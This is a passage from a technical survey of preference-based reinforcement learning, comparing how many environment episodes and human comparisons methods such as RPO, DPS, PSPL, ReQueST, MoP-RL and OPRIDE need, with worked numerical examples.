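For a robot with a camera, REGIME assumes that known features determine the transitions, which lets it replace S with the number of features. The method in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) makes the same assumption and also explores with its uncertainty as the only reward. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound of d³H⁶/ε² episodes for reward-free exploration with d linear features. With d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 6.4 trillion episodes, which is lower than S²AH³/ε² only when there are more than about 900 places.

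According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), learning in linear Markov decision processes is no harder when the reward is unknown. This is compatible with the factor of S found earlier, because bounds in terms of the feature dimension d are too coarse to show the difference. A tabular process is the special case d = SA, where even a bound proportional to d² would exceed S²A.

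Where no such features exist, the kind of access can matter more. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner with a set of candidate value functions, such as neural networks, that each predict the future reward of every action in every state. The set need only contain the correct function. The environment must also have low coverability, meaning that for some moderate C, a fixed distribution over state-action pairs gives each pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. For example, passers-by make every image new for a robot beside a busy street, but if the robot itself has 100 positions and 10 actions, C is at most 1,000.

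The learner tests a candidate function by checking whether its prediction for an action agrees with the reward received plus its prediction for the next state. Chance makes this test misleading. Suppose an action gives no reward itself and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, so the action is worth 5. The correct function is off by 5 on every try, while a wrong function that values both next states at 5 has no error. With rollouts, the learner may never see the same image again, and then it cannot average out the randomness. With resets, it can return to the state, repeat the action 100 times and compare 5 with the average, which is usually within 0.5 of it. The wrong function then no longer looks better than the correct one, and later rewards will show that it is wrong.

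The SimGolf algorithm builds on this idea. The number of episodes it needs depends on C, H, ε and the logarithm of the number of candidates, but not on the number of states. The best earlier guarantees for rollout-only access needed a much stronger assumption about the candidates, roughly that applying one step of planning to any candidate gives another candidate in the set. This comparison of known guarantees does not prove that rollouts must fail. SimGolf takes too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient but needs stronger assumptions about the environment and the candidates.

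Resets have some practical support. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to saved states, achieved scores in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that agents trained on plain rollouts had not matched by 2024. The policies that SimGolf and RVFS produce need no resets after training, so a robot could train in simulation and then work where it cannot undo its actions. But both algorithms require a numeric reward at every step, which a learner with only comparisons would first have to estimate.

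## Choosing policies and questions together

REGIME finishes exploring before anyone answers a question, so the answers cannot direct the exploration. Other methods alternate between rollouts and questions, so each answer can influence which policies the learner runs next. Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, works this way and avoids REGIME's intractable search for the best pair of policies.

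### A random reward in every round

A round of RPO has four steps:

1. The learner fits weights θ̂ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws random weights θ̃ from a normal distribution with centre θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹. V is the design matrix, and β sets the size of the region that contains the true weights with high probability.
3. A reinforcement learning routine trains a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward with weights θ̃.
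4. The learner runs the new policy and the previous round's policy once each, and a person compares the two trajectories.

Training a policy for θ̃ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the drawn reward is a sum over the steps of the episode, unlike REGIME's score.

The learner explores because the drawn weights vary most for the features it knows least about. Take a car whose design matrix has an entry of 100 for speed and 1 for clearance from other cars. With β = 1, the drawn weight on speed typically stays within 0.1 of its fitted value, while the weight on clearance typically moves by up to 1. If the fitted weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.1 for clearance, clearance outweighs speed in about two draws out of five, and its weight is negative in nearly half. The routine may therefore train a car that stays far away from all others in one round and a car that drives right up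 to them in the next. Comparing the two gives the learner information about the weight on clearance. After 99 comparisons that differ by 1 in clearance, the spread of that weight has also shrunk to 0.1, and successive policies hardly differ. On a real road, someone would have to prevent the learner from trying the negative weights.

The proof makes this precise. Write π′ for the previous policy and φ(π) for the expected features of a policy π. If the true weights were θ, the largest possible improvement over π′ would be

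f(θ) = max over π of θ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)).

A draw is optimistic if f(θ̃) is at least as large as f at every point in the region of plausible weights. Since f is a maximum of linear functions, it is convex and reaches its highest value in the region at a point on the edge. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so f is at least as high everywhere beyond that point in the outward direction. A normal draw lands there whenever it is more than one standard deviation out in that direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a simpler lower bound of 8.6%. Either probability is enough because neither shrinks as learning continues or the number of features grows. In an optimistic round, the new policy is either close to optimal or differs from the previous one in a direction the learner knows little about, so the comparison is informative.

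### How many rounds RPO needs

With draws centred on θ̂, RPO keeps the regret low. Leaving out logarithms, the total over T rounds is at most about

√(κd³T),

where each round contributes the average loss of its two policies. Low regret does not guarantee that the last policy is good, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also analyse a version with draws centred on zero. It averages the fitted weights from all rounds, trains a final policy for that average and returns an ε-optimal policy after about

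κd³/ε² rounds.

In this second version, the answers do not affect which policies the algorithm chooses, because V depends only on the trajectories. The algorithm asks a question in every round, but people could just as well answer all the questions at the end, as in REGIME.

The next table compares the number of comparisons with REGIME's, for ten features and ε = 0.1.

| Largest reward gap | κ | REGIME, κ²d²/ε² | RPO, κd³/ε² |
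|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 | 510,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 4.9 million | 2.2 million |
| 5 | 150 | 226 million | 15 million |

The additional factor of d comes from drawing at random. A normal draw in d dimensions lands about √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the plausible region is, which multiplies the possible loss by √d and the number of rounds by d. The lower power of κ comes from the tighter error bound on the fitted weights, and that bound could also help REGIME.

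### Asking only about the best pairs

RPO waits for an answer in every round, and many of those answers are uninformative. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm, LRPO-OD, gathers a batch of trajectory pairs before requesting any comparisons. It leaves the fitted weights and the design matrix unchanged during a batch. In each round, it draws new weights from the same distribution and runs the resulting policy alongside a fixed policy trained for the fitted weights. It also tracks what the determinant of V would be if people compared every pair once. The batch ends when this value exceeds the determinant at the start of the batch by a chosen factor, such as 2.

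The learner then picks its questions by greedy D-optimal design. At each step, it adds the pair in the batch that raises the determinant most, and it may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair would give, or when it has as many questions as the batch has pairs.

Suppose the car's design matrix again has entries of 100 and 1, and the learner collects 60 pairs that differ by 1 in speed. The determinant rises only from 100 to 160, so the batch continues. The next pair differs by 1 in clearance, which raises the determinant to 160 × 2 = 320 and ends the batch. If the learner instead asked only about the clearance pair, the determinant would rise from 100 to 200, 300 and then 400, so three questions would raise it more than those 61 did.

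However, all three questions are about the same pair, and the theory assumes that the answers are independent. Wang and colleagues doubt that one person would judge the same pair independently each time, so the learner would probably need to ask three people. The determinant also counts a comparison fully even when its answer is predictable, so the design doesn't address κ.

The greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible log-determinant for the same number of questions. This guarantee holds because a pair adds less information when the learner has already chosen similar ones. The regret bound is larger than RPO's by only a constant factor. The number of batches grows with d log T. With ten features, a doubling rule, T = 10,000 and feature differences of length at most 1, there are at most about 100 batches. People could therefore answer in about 100 sittings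 instead of 10,000, and several people could share the questions in each sitting.

### Balancing a pole with 150 comparisons

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. The preferences came from the simulator's own reward function rather than from people. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that alternates between collecting rollouts and adjusting the policy. Each run had 30 rounds with 30 PPO steps per round. In every round, the learner ran each of its two policies five times for 150 time steps, which gave five pairs to compare. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and reported medians.

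RPO used at most 150 comparisons per run. Its policies performed about as well as those from PPO trained on the true reward, which PPO queried 4,915,200 times. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward of the three methods tested, with significantly fewer comparisons than RPO or a version that used batches but compared every pair. In a separate test with draws centred on zero, all three methods again ended with good policies, and LRPO-OD again used the fewest comparisons. The policies performed badly during training, as expected when the learner only explores.

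Comparing 150 questions with 4.9 million reward values overstates the saving, because the two numbers measure different things. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues calculate the 4.9 million as 24 × 4,096 × 50, which suggests that PPO ran 4,096 copies of the cart for 24 time steps in each of 50 PPO steps. At that rate, the 900 PPO steps in a run of RPO would take 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. Only 45,000 of those 88 million steps come from the trajectories that the learner offered for comparison.

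The extra interaction hardly matters in this simulator. A run took 2 minutes and 50 seconds on one computer, while a person who needs ten seconds per comparison would take 25 minutes to make 150. The same interaction would take about 205 days on a physical robot that needs thirty seconds for an attempt of 150 steps.

### What happens inside the training routine

The rate κd³/ε² counts rounds, and every round calls the training routine. If the routine runs M episodes per call, T rounds take about T × M episodes, plus two rollouts per round. The theory assumes only that the routine finishes in polynomial time and returns a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The regret bound also leaves out the routine's episodes, so a robot can fall a thousand times while training for one drawn reward without adding to the regret, as long as the finished policy walks.

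On the ten-step lock, for example, a draw may put a large positive weight on opening the lock. RPO then shows people an open lock in its next rollout, but only because the routine has already found the ten right actions. The routine does all the exploring the lock requires, and the count of rounds does not include that exploring. If the routine starts afresh in every call, it has to find the same actions again for each new draw.

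Each call also needs more episodes as ε shrinks. To return an ε-optimal policy, each call must be accurate to within a fraction of ε, which under standard bounds for a known reward takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². The number of rounds also grows as 1/ε², so the total number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving ε makes it 16 times larger.

Reward-free exploration would avoid the repetition, because the learner could explore once and then plan for every drawn reward from the same data. In the worst case, this takes about S times as many episodes as a single call, while T separate calls take T times as many. With S = 100 and T = 510,000 rounds from the table above, exploring once would cut the number of episodes about 5,000-fold. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that the routines used in practice, such as PPO, are not reward-free. They leave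 open whether a practical reward-free routine exists and whether their method could work with fewer calls.

LRPO-OD saves people time but doesn't solve this problem, because it still trains a policy in every round, plus one more for each batch.

### One training run, with questions along the way

Wang and colleagues use a single run of a reinforcement learning algorithm to do all the exploring under rollout-only access, while an interface supplies the rewards the algorithm needs. The interface runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀, and maintains a set of reward functions consistent with people's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks how much the difference in reward between τ and τ₀ varies across this set. If it varies little, the interface returns one of the values without querying people. Otherwise, people compare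 τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface converts τ's share of wins into a reward.

The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with a numeric reward, provided that it tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn and on the accuracy required, but not on the number of episodes. The guarantee covers all of the training, with episodes and comparisons counted separately.

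This requires people to answer the same question many times. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give the total number of questions for d features as κ²d³/ε², which is κ times the total for their own method. A single trajectory needs about κ²d/ε₀² repetitions, where ε₀ is the accuracy of the reward. With κ = 5.1, d = 10 and ε₀ = 0.05, people would compare the same two trajectories about 100,000 times. Good trajectories also nearly always beat the random τ₀, so later comparisons reveal little. RPO compares recent policies with each other, which keeps the gaps between them smaller in practice, though its bound still assumes the worst case.

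Wang and colleagues also adapted one algorithm to use comparisons directly, asking a question in every round. The bound on the number of comparisons then grew linearly with the complexity of the reward, instead of with its cube. But it also grew with the complexity of the transitions, so people had to answer more questions when the environment was harder to learn.

### Training inside a guess about the world

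The learner can also avoid hidden interaction by training its policies in a model. In Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), by Novoseller and colleagues, the learner keeps beliefs about both the transition probabilities and the reward. In each round it draws two environments from these beliefs, each with its own transitions and rewards, and computes the best policy for each by dynamic programming. It then runs both policies in the real environment and asks a person to compare the results. The consequences of a rarely tried action vary widely between draws, so eventually a draw makes the action look worth trying.

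In DPS, every environment step belongs to a trajectory that a person judges. Novoseller and colleagues chose this setting deliberately, noting that methods that minimise the number of questions typically assume that simulation between questions takes few resources, whereas they treat an experiment as taking as many resources as an answer. DPS works with a finite number of states under rollout-only access. Its guarantee on regret over environment steps is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a number of steps for a particular ε.

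*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two draws in Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), but starts with N recorded comparisons. The learner uses these to update its beliefs about both the transitions and the reward before it runs any policies. Two numbers describe how consistently the person who made the comparisons chooses and how well they know the true reward. PSPL aims only for a good final policy, so the performance of earlier policies doesn't matter.

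Leaving out logarithms, the final loss after K rounds is at most about √(S²AH³/K), so PSPL needs

S²AH³/ε² rounds.

The formula is the same as for reward-free exploration, but here each round also takes a comparison. In the earlier example with 100 states, ten actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 80 billion questions for people to answer. REGIME's bound on comparisons does not depend on the number of states. Both are upper bounds, so PSPL may not need that many answers, but the guaranteed number can be this large when people have to judge every exploratory rollout.

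With a nearly perfect judge, 100 recorded comparisons make the full bound about 185,000 times smaller, whatever the size of the environment. This is hard to believe, because in the same example 100 pairs of trajectories contain only 4,000 steps, while there are 20,000 combinations of state, action and step to learn about. The analysis assumes that the optimal policy has some chance of reaching every state at every step, but that chance does not appear in the bound.

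Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version, which refits the model to a random selection of the data instead of computing exact beliefs. With 1,000 recorded comparisons, it had lower regret than both DPS and Pacchiano and colleagues' method, but the experiments covered only two small benchmark environments, over five runs. DPS also received the recorded data, but Pacchiano and colleagues' method did not because it cannot use them.

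### Smooth environments

Both DPS and PSPL require a finite list of states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) instead assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action. How smooth they are is specified by a known kernel, which measures the similarity between two state–action pairs. The paper's algorithm, PROSTO, has rollout-only access and plans from its recorded transitions. It runs two policies per round and receives one comparison, so K rounds take 2KH environment steps and K comparisons.

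PROSTO adds random noise to the fitted reward because a fixed bonus for uncertain trajectories would require the learner to know the whole trajectory before the episode starts, which is impossible when the transitions are random. This reason applies to the other methods too. Noise in the reward of each state and action has a similar effect, and the learner can add it step by step.

Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the average regret per round goes to zero for every kernel in a widely used family, and that the computing time is polynomial. How fast the average regret falls depends on the smoothness, which they describe with a number β_p above 1.

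| β_p | Average regret falls at least as fast as | Rounds needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | K^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as many |
| 3 | K^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Very large | nearly K^(−1/2) | about 4 times as many |

For rough functions, the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful in practice. PROSTO needs an answer from a person in every round, so it requires as many human answers as rounds of interaction with the environment. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could improve the rate.

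### Rounds without a question

A learner that can skip questions can explore for as long as it needs without taking up anyone's time. The algorithm PR-LSVI in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* does this under rollout-only access. It assumes a linear Markov decision process and, like PROSTO, plans from recorded transitions with random noise added. Each round compares the newest policy with the previous one, as in RPO. The learner considers pairs of rewards drawn at random from the current distribution and measures how much, on average, the two rewards in a pair differ in the gap they give between the trajectories. It asks a person only if this average difference exceeds a threshold.

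A higher threshold means fewer questions and more regret. If the threshold is T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of comparisons as T^(2b). The table shows this for a million rounds, leaving out all other factors.

| b | Average regret per round | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 |

The number of comparisons depends on the threshold, not on the number of rounds. For a small average regret, ten features, five steps, weights of length at most 1 and a total reward of at most 1, the full bounds give roughly 5,000 rounds per comparison. A companion algorithm for nonlinear environments draws both the transitions and the reward at random, as DPS does. In its bounds, the number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward but not on that of the transitions, which affects only the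 regret. Skipping questions can therefore spare people the extra work that a hard environment would cause.

| Method | Access | Interaction needed to train a policy | What the guarantee counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO and LRPO-OD | Rollouts, plus a training routine | Whatever the routine uses, in every round | Rounds and regret, without training |
| Wang and colleagues' interface | Rollouts | One training run in total | Episodes and comparisons, separately |
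| DPS | Rollouts, finite states | None beyond the compared rollouts | Regret over environment steps |
| PSPL | Rollouts, finite states, recorded comparisons | None beyond the compared rollouts | Rounds, with one comparison each |
| PROSTO | Rollouts, smooth environment | None beyond the compared rollouts | Regret, with one comparison per round |
| PR-LSVI | Rollouts, linear environment | None beyond the two rollouts per round | Regret and comparisons, separately |

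### How few questions low regret allows

No algorithm can improve how PR-LSVI's trade-off depends on the number of rounds. This limit comes from Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023). *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* studies a simpler problem, in which the learner sees a situation each round, picks two of A actions, and may ask which is better. The actions do not affect later situations, so there is no environment to explore. The paper's guarantees bound both regret and the number of comparisons.

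They prove that any algorithm whose regret never exceeds the order of √(AT) must, in some problem, ask a number of questions proportional to T. In the hard problem, the best action beats the others by only √(A/T). With two actions and 20,000 rounds, this margin is 0.01, and detecting it takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons. The learner therefore remains unsure which action is best for much of the 20,000 rounds, and if it stops asking, it risks more regret than the guarantee permits.

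Larger margins make the problem much easier. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function that is consistent with the answers so far and requests a comparison only when these functions disagree about the best action. The number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the margin but, apart from logarithmic factors, not with T. Increasing the margin from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore makes the inverse-square factor 100 times smaller.

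Reaching an average regret of ε per round therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons in the worst case. RPO's rate depends on ε in the same way, and better exploration could not remove this dependence, because the worst-case problem involves no exploration. The bound does not apply to the episodes inside RPO's training routine, so those may well be avoidable.

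## Using a learned model or stored data instead of new exploration

A learner can fit a model of the environment once and do everything else inside it, instead of exploring again for every new reward as RPO's training routine does. REGIME chose its policies in such a model but still ran them in the real environment to produce the trajectories for comparison. Other methods generate the trajectories in the model, so people judge behaviour that never happened in the real environment. Once the model exists, generating a new trajectory takes only computing time, as it did for Sadigh and colleagues, who already knew their car's equations of motion.

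However, the model can replace new exploration only in the parts of the environment that its training data cover. After 100 random episodes on the ten-step lock, there is a 91% chance that the lock has never opened. In that case, a model fitted to those episodes can't reliably predict what follows the tenth right action.

### Labels for imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which has three steps. First, without involving people, the agent follows random policies in the training environment and fits a generative model p(τ) to the recorded trajectories. The model gives a probability for each starting state and each next state, so it can generate new trajectories and measure how realistic a given one is. Second, the algorithm synthesises trajectories, a person labels them, and neural networks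 learn to predict the labels. Third, the agent plans in the same generative model to maximise the predicted reward.

The person looks at one trajectory at a time and labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, rather than comparing two trajectories. Each label has a fixed reward, and the learned reward of a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probability of each label. In one test, good steps earned 1, unsafe steps −10 and neutral steps 0, so a step that was 90% likely to be neutral and 10% likely to be unsafe would have a learned reward of −1. A trajectory of 50 steps takes 50 labels, so it is hard to measure these label counts against numbers of comparisons. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could in principle replace the labels.

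In each round, the algorithm synthesises four trajectories with different objectives:

- One maximises the disagreement among the networks about the labels.
- One maximises the predicted reward. If the person labels it neutral or unsafe, they have caught an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
- One minimises the predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches.
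- One is as different as possible from everything labelled so far. This helps most at the start, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide.

Write J(τ) for the objective. The algorithm searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate has J = 2 and log p = −10, and another has J = 1 and log p = −2. The first is more informative, but the model rates the second as about 3,000 times more likely. The algorithm picks the first if λ is below 0.125 and the second if it is above.

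At λ = 0, the algorithm may choose every state freely, even if no actions could produce the sequence. At λ = ∞, it chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the model predicts the later states.

### A trap in the far corner

The first test environment was a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The agent started in the corner by the goal during training and in the corner by the trap during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used feedback only on real trajectories from the training environment. One followed the policy that looked best under its current reward, and the other acted at random.

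ReQueST learned to label every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two learners recognised none of the unsafe states. Their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task from the new starting corner.

ReQueST's questions also corrected the first reward model's error about the goal. Reddy and colleagues' initial demonstrations led up and to the right, and the model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore ended beyond the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

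This test provides little evidence about learned models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the equation of motion into the program. They also set λ to 0 and used single-step questions. At top speed the agent needs at least 141 steps to cross the map diagonally, but a question could show it crossing in one. The learner could therefore ask about any position without the agent having to travel there. When the agent stayed in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the other learners, or did worse, since labels for the far corner were no use there.

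Car Racing, a video game seen from above, required a learned model. One network compressed each image to 32 numbers, and another predicted how these numbers would change. When the algorithm chose the states freely, nobody could interpret the resulting trajectories, even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each question from a recorded state and used λ = ∞. ReQueST earned more true reward than the learners restricted to real trajectories, mainly because those learners asked questions that varied little and rarely showed the car leaving the road. It also beat a version that generated questions by taking random actions in the same model, so the choice of questions mattered too. Of the four objectives, minimising the predicted reward helped most.

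Car Racing used the same starting positions in training and testing, so only the navigation task shows an agent handling a new start. A third experiment used handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. ReQueST did much better than a learner whose queries covered only the training digits, but Reddy and colleagues had fitted ReQueST's generative model to all ten digits.

All of these tests used simulated users. Rahtz and colleagues (2022) later tried ReQueST with human labellers in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The task was to collect objects in a first-person 3D world, and their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

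### Questions from the planner's search

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) returns to comparisons because labelling every state is a lot of work for people. Its method, MoP-RL, produces the questions it asks people as a by-product of planning. To choose an action, the planner samples many action sequences and uses the learned model to predict their results. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The robot then executes the first action of the final plan, and the planner starts again.

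MoP-RL saves some predicted trajectories from every round. Those from the early rounds vary widely, while those from the last round show what scores well under the current reward. MoP-RL then asks people to compare the pairs with the highest information gain. Because the trajectories are only predicted, people can object to a plan before the robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without a dynamics model. Both methods first explored without asking for comparisons, then learned from the same number of them. The paper counts interaction in episodes.

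| Task | Comparisons | Method | Episodes of exploration | Later episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, agent sees its position | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, agent sees images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch with a robot arm | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward −46.1 |
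| | | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far less interaction, but their result tables for the simple maze and the robot arm list only the episodes after exploration. With exploration included, MoP-RL used about three times as many episodes as PEBBLE in the simple maze and ten times as many with the arm, where it also reached a better reward. It used fewer episodes in total only in the maze with images.

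When several people teach the same robot in the simple maze, each new person adds 30 episodes with MoP-RL and 200 with PEBBLE. Even if PEBBLE could reuse its own exploration, both methods would have used the same total number of episodes after five people, and MoP-RL would have used fewer from the sixth onward. Each person would still have to answer 60 questions.

The model can also turn a few demonstrations into extra training data. The learner imitates the demonstrations inside the model while adding random actions, and treats trajectories with more randomness as worse. These comparisons require no human answers or interaction with the environment. With ten demonstrations, the success rate in the maze with images rose from 25% to 69%. The answers in all these experiments came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped nearly equal pairs, so the results don't show how well people can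 judge imagined trajectories.

### Learning the model along the way

*UBP2* collects no data in advance and learns the dynamics and the reward together, as DPS does for a finite list of states. It trains several networks for each of three quantities: the next state, the reward, and the value of what comes after the planned steps. It plans 7 or 11 steps ahead and, to guide exploration, adds bonuses to the predicted reward where the networks disagree. The robot executes the first action of the best plan. People compare ten-step segments of the robot's actual behaviour rather than behaviour predicted by the model.

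The tests covered ten simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 1 million environment steps. The number of comparisons ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering, and a program answered them using the true reward. Each comparison showed 20 steps, so a person answering them would have seen at most 1% of the robot's steps in the easiest tasks and 20% in the hardest.

UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the whole of training, so early success counts. Two methods without a dynamics model, RUNE and MRN, averaged 61% and 62%. A version of UBP2 with the model but without the bonuses or the rule for choosing questions averaged 63%. The model therefore seems to have helped little until the learner also used it to decide where to explore.

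Knowledge of the environment appears to have been scarcer than knowledge of the reward. Removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the average to 70%, whereas removing the bonus for an uncertain reward lowered it by less than one point. Removing the rule for choosing questions, which favours pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, lowered the average to 69%. Each of these variants had only five runs per task.

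### When the model is wrong

A person's answer can be right even when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that a car braking late on ice will stop before a crossing, and a person prefers this to a trajectory in which the car slides across. The learner correctly infers that stopping is better. But the planner uses the same model, so the car will brake too late on real ice. If the reward also depends on actions, as in MoP-RL's robot-arm task, the learner may also learn to reward late braking itself.

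Some questions will also be about behaviour that the real system cannot produce. Even accurate answers to them may have no effect on what the agent should do, and then the person's time is wasted.

Searching for informative questions makes both problems more likely. A search for uncertain or novel trajectories moves away from the recorded data, and the model is least reliable where it has no data. A search for high reward tends to find trajectories that look good because of model errors. Small errors also accumulate. A model that overestimates every one-metre step by 2% is a metre off after 50 steps. This may be why planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 made UBP2 worse on all five tasks in one test, although it helped on three others.

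Raising λ keeps questions close to the recorded data but makes them less informative. When the researchers made a trained UBP2 avoid uncertainty by subtracting its uncertainty bonuses instead of adding them, its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 31%. They suspect that the networks' disagreement is a useful signal for exploring but a poor measure of risk.

Reddy and colleagues say the main practical limitation of ReQueST is its dynamics model, which is hard to learn from data collected in advance in complex visual environments. UBP2 also had trouble with images, doing worse than a method without a dynamics model in one of two image-based tasks, a simulated running cheetah.

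A learned model lets people label simulated crashes instead of real ones, but random exploration to train the model may cause real crashes. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing one model for many tasks, or training it on safe expert demonstrations. But safe demonstrations contain no crashes, so the model would have to extrapolate in the situations where a mistake matters most.

### Questions from recordings

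A learner that asks people only about recorded behaviour never shows them anything impossible. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents OPRL, a method in which a person compares short segments of stored trajectories. The learner fits several reward networks to the answers, uses them to predict a reward for every recorded step, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds a policy from fixed data. None of this requires a simulator or new interaction with the environment, because someone else has already done the exploration.

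OPRL asks about pairs of segments on which its reward networks disagree. It scores each pair as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that rank the first segment higher, so an even split scores highest. In a small maze with 1 million recorded steps, 15 comparisons produced a policy nearly as good as one trained on the true reward. Ten comparisons closed 94% of the gap between a random policy and the policy trained on the true reward, compared with 78% when all the questions were chosen at random.

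The learned behaviour can differ from anything in the recordings. In one dataset, a robot travelled between random points in an open area. All six participants in a pilot study taught it to circle the area counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a full circle. This was possible because the offline algorithm can join parts of different trajectories. In another dataset, a cart moved at random and its pole was upright for an average of 23 out of 200 steps. After training, the pole stayed up for 111 steps.

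A policy can perform well even if the comparisons taught the learner little. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero or a constant, then trained policies on the result. Performance dropped by 20% or more on their measure in only five datasets. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings come from an expert, the trained policy acts like an expert whatever the reward. Comparisons matter when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks.

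Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPRIDE* that OPRL can waste questions on parts of the reward that make no difference to the best policy. OPRIDE trains a value function for each candidate reward, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. It then looks for the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most between these functions. Suppose one value function gives two trajectories values of 8 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 0. The values differ, but under both functions the first trajectory is better by 5, so asking which is better would not help to choose between the functions. If the second function gave 4 and 7 instead, the two functions would rank the trajectories differently, and the pair would make a good question.

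With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, while the best competing method averaged 57 and OPRL averaged 30. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the averages were 57, 53 and 27. Here too, some of the performance comes from the data. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero, the same offline algorithm scored 58 at pushing an object, compared with 59 for OPRIDE. At sweeping, it scored 29 and OPRIDE scored 79, so the ten comparisons made a large difference there.

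Their theory separates the two costs. Leaving out logarithms and the length of the task, the loss of the final policy is at most about

√(C₁/N) + √(κd/K) + √(C₂/N),

where N is the size of the dataset, K is the number of comparisons and d measures the complexity of the reward. C₁ and C₂ grow when the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour poorly. If the learner may run new policies to create its questions, the last term disappears.

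C₂ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the recordings do. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a doorway and the recordings spend 0.1% there, the ratio is 100, and the same guarantee requires a dataset 100 times as large as it would with a ratio of 1. If the recordings never enter the doorway, there is no guarantee. More comparisons shrink only the middle term.

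### What one environment cannot show

Behaviour that a robot can't reach during training can become important when the robot uses its learned reward in another environment. In ReQueST, the labels for the far corner didn't help the agent in the training environment, but they were decisive once it started next to the trap.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that when rewards are weighted sums of features, even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous in another. If two trajectories in the second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of feature differences from the first can produce, some wrong weights fit every possible answer in the first environment but not in the second.

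Suppose a robot loses 1 point for crossing a carpet and 1 for passing close to a glass wall. In its first building, every carpet lies beside a glass wall, so the two features always change together. People's answers can show that crossing loses 2 points in total, but no amount of exploration or questioning there can distinguish the true weights of −1 and −1 from weights of −2 for carpet and 0 for glass. In a second building, a carpet lies in an open hall, and a detour around it loses 1.5 points. The robot should cross, which loses only 1 point, but if it learned the wrong weights, it calculates a loss of 2 and takes the detour.

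A synthesised trajectory could show a carpet without a glass wall, if the model can depict that and the search is free to choose states. A model trained only on data where the two appear together may not be able to separate them. CRED avoids this extrapolation by changing the environment itself between questions.

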